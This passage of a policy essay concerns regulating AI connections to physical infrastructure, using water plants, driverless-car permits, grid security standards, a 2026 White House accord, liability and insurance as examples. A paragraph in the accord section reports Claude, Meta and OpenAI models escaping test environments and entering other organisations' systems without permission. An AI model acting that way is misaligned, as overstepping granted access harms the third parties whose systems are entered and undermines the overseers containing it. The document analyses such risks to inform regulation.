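The advice about suppliers matters because some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A waterworks could give an AI access to its plant by replacing an old controller with one of these devices. If the town followed the rest of the advice, its AI would receive readings through a one-way link and the manager would keep typing in the doses.

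This guidance deals with connections more directly than the EU's AI Act does, but it is voluntary, so a utility can ignore it without breaking the law. It might still matter in court, where a lawyer for poisoned residents could ask why the utility had disregarded the advice of nine government agencies.

Technical standards could make some of this advice easier to enforce. CISA and the other agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial plants. In early 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, began an initiative on AI agents that includes work on how an agent identifies itself and how its owner authorises it to act. If every agent had its own identity, a control system could refuse its commands, and investigators could tell its actions from a person's. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

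### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision for the most advanced models: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

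They had good reason to include that promise. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. These companies employ many experts and would be embarrassed by an escape, yet their test systems had wider access than they intended. A town council would probably find it harder to isolate an AI.

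The accord addresses unintended access, so it doesn't cover access that people give an AI on purpose, such as when a customer connects a model to a chemical plant. It also covers only the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

In December the companies agreed to some deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish their work.

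The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke its promises might lose customers or provoke Congress into passing a law. American regulators can sometimes act against companies that mislead customers, but nobody has tested whether that power would cover a broken promise of this kind.

### Permission before use

California's rules for driverless cars are an example of a binding limit on software's connection to the physical world. A company needs permits before software may drive a car on public roads without a person at the wheel. It must specify the roads, speeds and weather its cars can handle. Before it can offer them to the public, it must design them so that they can't drive themselves in any other conditions. It must also show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages.

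California can take away a company's permits to operate driverless cars. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked down, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. A federal regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The fine was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, but the company never recovered from the suspension.

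These rules cover one state. The federal government doesn't approve cars before sale, and American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Europe approves vehicles in advance, but the AI Act's requirements apply to them only indirectly. According to Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, officials must take those requirements into account when they write certain vehicle rules.

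Electricity companies in North America face another binding limit, which applies to all software. Security standards for the more important grid control systems require operators to block all network access by default and record a reason for each exception, so an operator may connect an AI but has to justify the connection. Auditors check the records, and the maximum penalty is more than $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

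| Rule | Connections it covers | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI safety components in infrastructure | Makers, and operators designated as critical | The maker, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Guidance from nine agencies | AI in industrial control systems | Nobody | The operator, if it wants to | Nothing directly |
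| White House accord | Access the developer didn't intend | Six companies, by promise | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Reputation |
| Standards for AI agents | Potentially, an agent's log-ins and permissions | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Depends on the law or contract | Depends on the law or contract |
| California's driverless permits | Software that drives on public roads | Companies that test or deploy the cars | State officials, before and after approval | Loss of the permit |
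| North American grid standards | Network links into important control systems | Grid operators | Auditors | Over $1 million a day per violation |

Of the rules in the table, only California's permits and the grid standards both limit physical connections and carry a penalty in December 2026. They apply to companies that operate physical equipment or put vehicles on the road.

### Why a waterworks is easier to regulate than a model

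A waterworks is easier to regulate than a general-purpose AI model. It has an address, an owner and usually a licence, and it can't move abroad to avoid an inspection. Its dangers are also specific, so an inspector can measure, for example, how much chlorine a pump delivers at full speed and order the town to fit a smaller pump. Nobody can test a general-purpose model in every situation where customers might use it, so a regulator has much more trouble deciding whether its developer has done enough.

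The difference between auditing a model and limiting the equipment it controls is greatest when a developer publishes the model's weights. An auditor who then finds a dangerous fault can warn people but can't make them stop using the model. A limit on a town's dosing pump works equally well whether the town rents its AI from OpenAI or downloads one for free.

EU law already places some of the responsibility on whoever makes the connection. Under the AI Act, a business that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties. The original developer normally has to help by supplying documents and technical access, but the amended rules release developers from this if they have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A town that ignored such a warning would have to meet the requirements without the developer's help.

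Regulating operators also suits governments that don't want a general AI law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a summit in New Delhi that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reports.

Operators still have some advantages over regulators, even though water systems can't leave the country. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, far more than it has developers of leading AI models, and many are small and short of money. Operators can also fight rules in court. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it before the end of the year.

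Rules for operators also do little about people who have no licence to lose, such as a criminal who breaks into the control system or a hobbyist with a robot arm. The rules don't prevent harm that an AI causes through its readers either, such as by helping to start a bank run. Someone who fears those dangers more than an accident at a waterworks has a stronger reason to want controls on developers too, even though these are hard to enforce.

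### Making firms count other people's losses

Regulators can't inspect every pump every day, so they also need operators to have their own reasons to be careful. A firm that pays for only a small share of the damage it causes will drop safety checks that are worth keeping, and legal liability increases that share.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI will have to prove the defect and that it caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. But a manufacturer that sells a dosing controller built with that software can be liable for the software's defects, so responsibility again falls on a company that courts can find.

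Liability has less effect on a firm that can't pay for all the damage it causes. To the earlier firm worth $10 million, a check that cost $5 and had a one in ten million chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster was worth only $1. Compulsory insurance gives the firm more reason to run the check, because an insurer with a lot to lose would charge a lower premium if it did. If *q* is the chance that the check prevents the disaster, *W* is what the firm is worth and *K* is the amount of insurance, the check is worth *q*(*K* + *W*) to the firm and its insurer together, as long as *K* + *W* is no more than the total damage.

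| Compulsory insurance | Value of the $5 check to firm and insurer |
|---|---|
| None | $1 |
| $5 million | $1.50 |
| $40 million | $5 |
| $990 million | $100 |

The check pays for itself only if the firm has to carry at least $40 million of insurance. California requires $5 million, which may be enough for most car crashes but would be far too little for this firm.

The insurer also has to know whether the firm carries out the check. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, solved a similar problem by sending inspectors to examine the boilers it covered. An insurer of AI systems could ask for logs of what the system did and who approved each action, or refuse to cover a pump that can deliver a poisonous dose.

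Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 10,000 plants use the same model, one fault could produce 10,000 claims at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could effectively ban connecting a model to a plant by refusing to cover it. Otherwise a firm could connect it uninsured. No insurer could pay for the loss of a whole country, so insurance offers little protection against the superintelligence disasters people fear most.

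Fines and damages also work less well against a town, because a council that has to pay for poisoning its residents will probably recover the money through their taxes or water bills. Rules that make managers personally responsible, or that let a regulator take over the plant, would put more of the consequences on the people who made the decision.

### When the AI is safer

Keeping AI away from controls can also lead to deaths. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims. Waymo helped write the study and has an interest in the result, but the difference is very large.

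About 39,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars had half the death rate of human drivers, a rule that needlessly kept humans doing 1% of the driving for another year would lead to roughly 200 more deaths. These victims would be hard to identify, and officials would be much more likely to be blamed for a death caused by a driverless car than for one of these. Regulators therefore have a political reason to be too cautious.

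An AI might also be safer than the manager at the waterworks, because it doesn't get tired and might notice a faulty sensor before she does. A rule that made it wait for her approval while contaminated water entered the pipes would do harm.

Still, success in driving is weak evidence about rare disasters. Minor crashes are common, so a fleet of driverless cars soon builds up a useful record, but mass poisonings are very rare. If AI ran 100 waterworks for five years without poisoning anyone, that would be 500 plant-years of operation. By a standard statistical rule, the true poisoning rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6% a year for each plant. Across 10,000 plants, that would mean 60 poisonings a year.

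Some limits preserve much more of the benefit than others. A smaller pump still lets the AI choose any safe dose and act at once, whereas human approval slows down good decisions as well as bad ones. California's rules likewise let a car drive itself in the conditions its maker has specified, without anyone having to approve each turn.

Where a hard limit isn't practical, a regulator could let an AI act alone only when the action makes things safer. For example, the AI might be allowed to stop a pump immediately but need the manager's approval to restart it. That would keep much of the benefit of a fast response, although a plant that stopped too often would leave the town without water.
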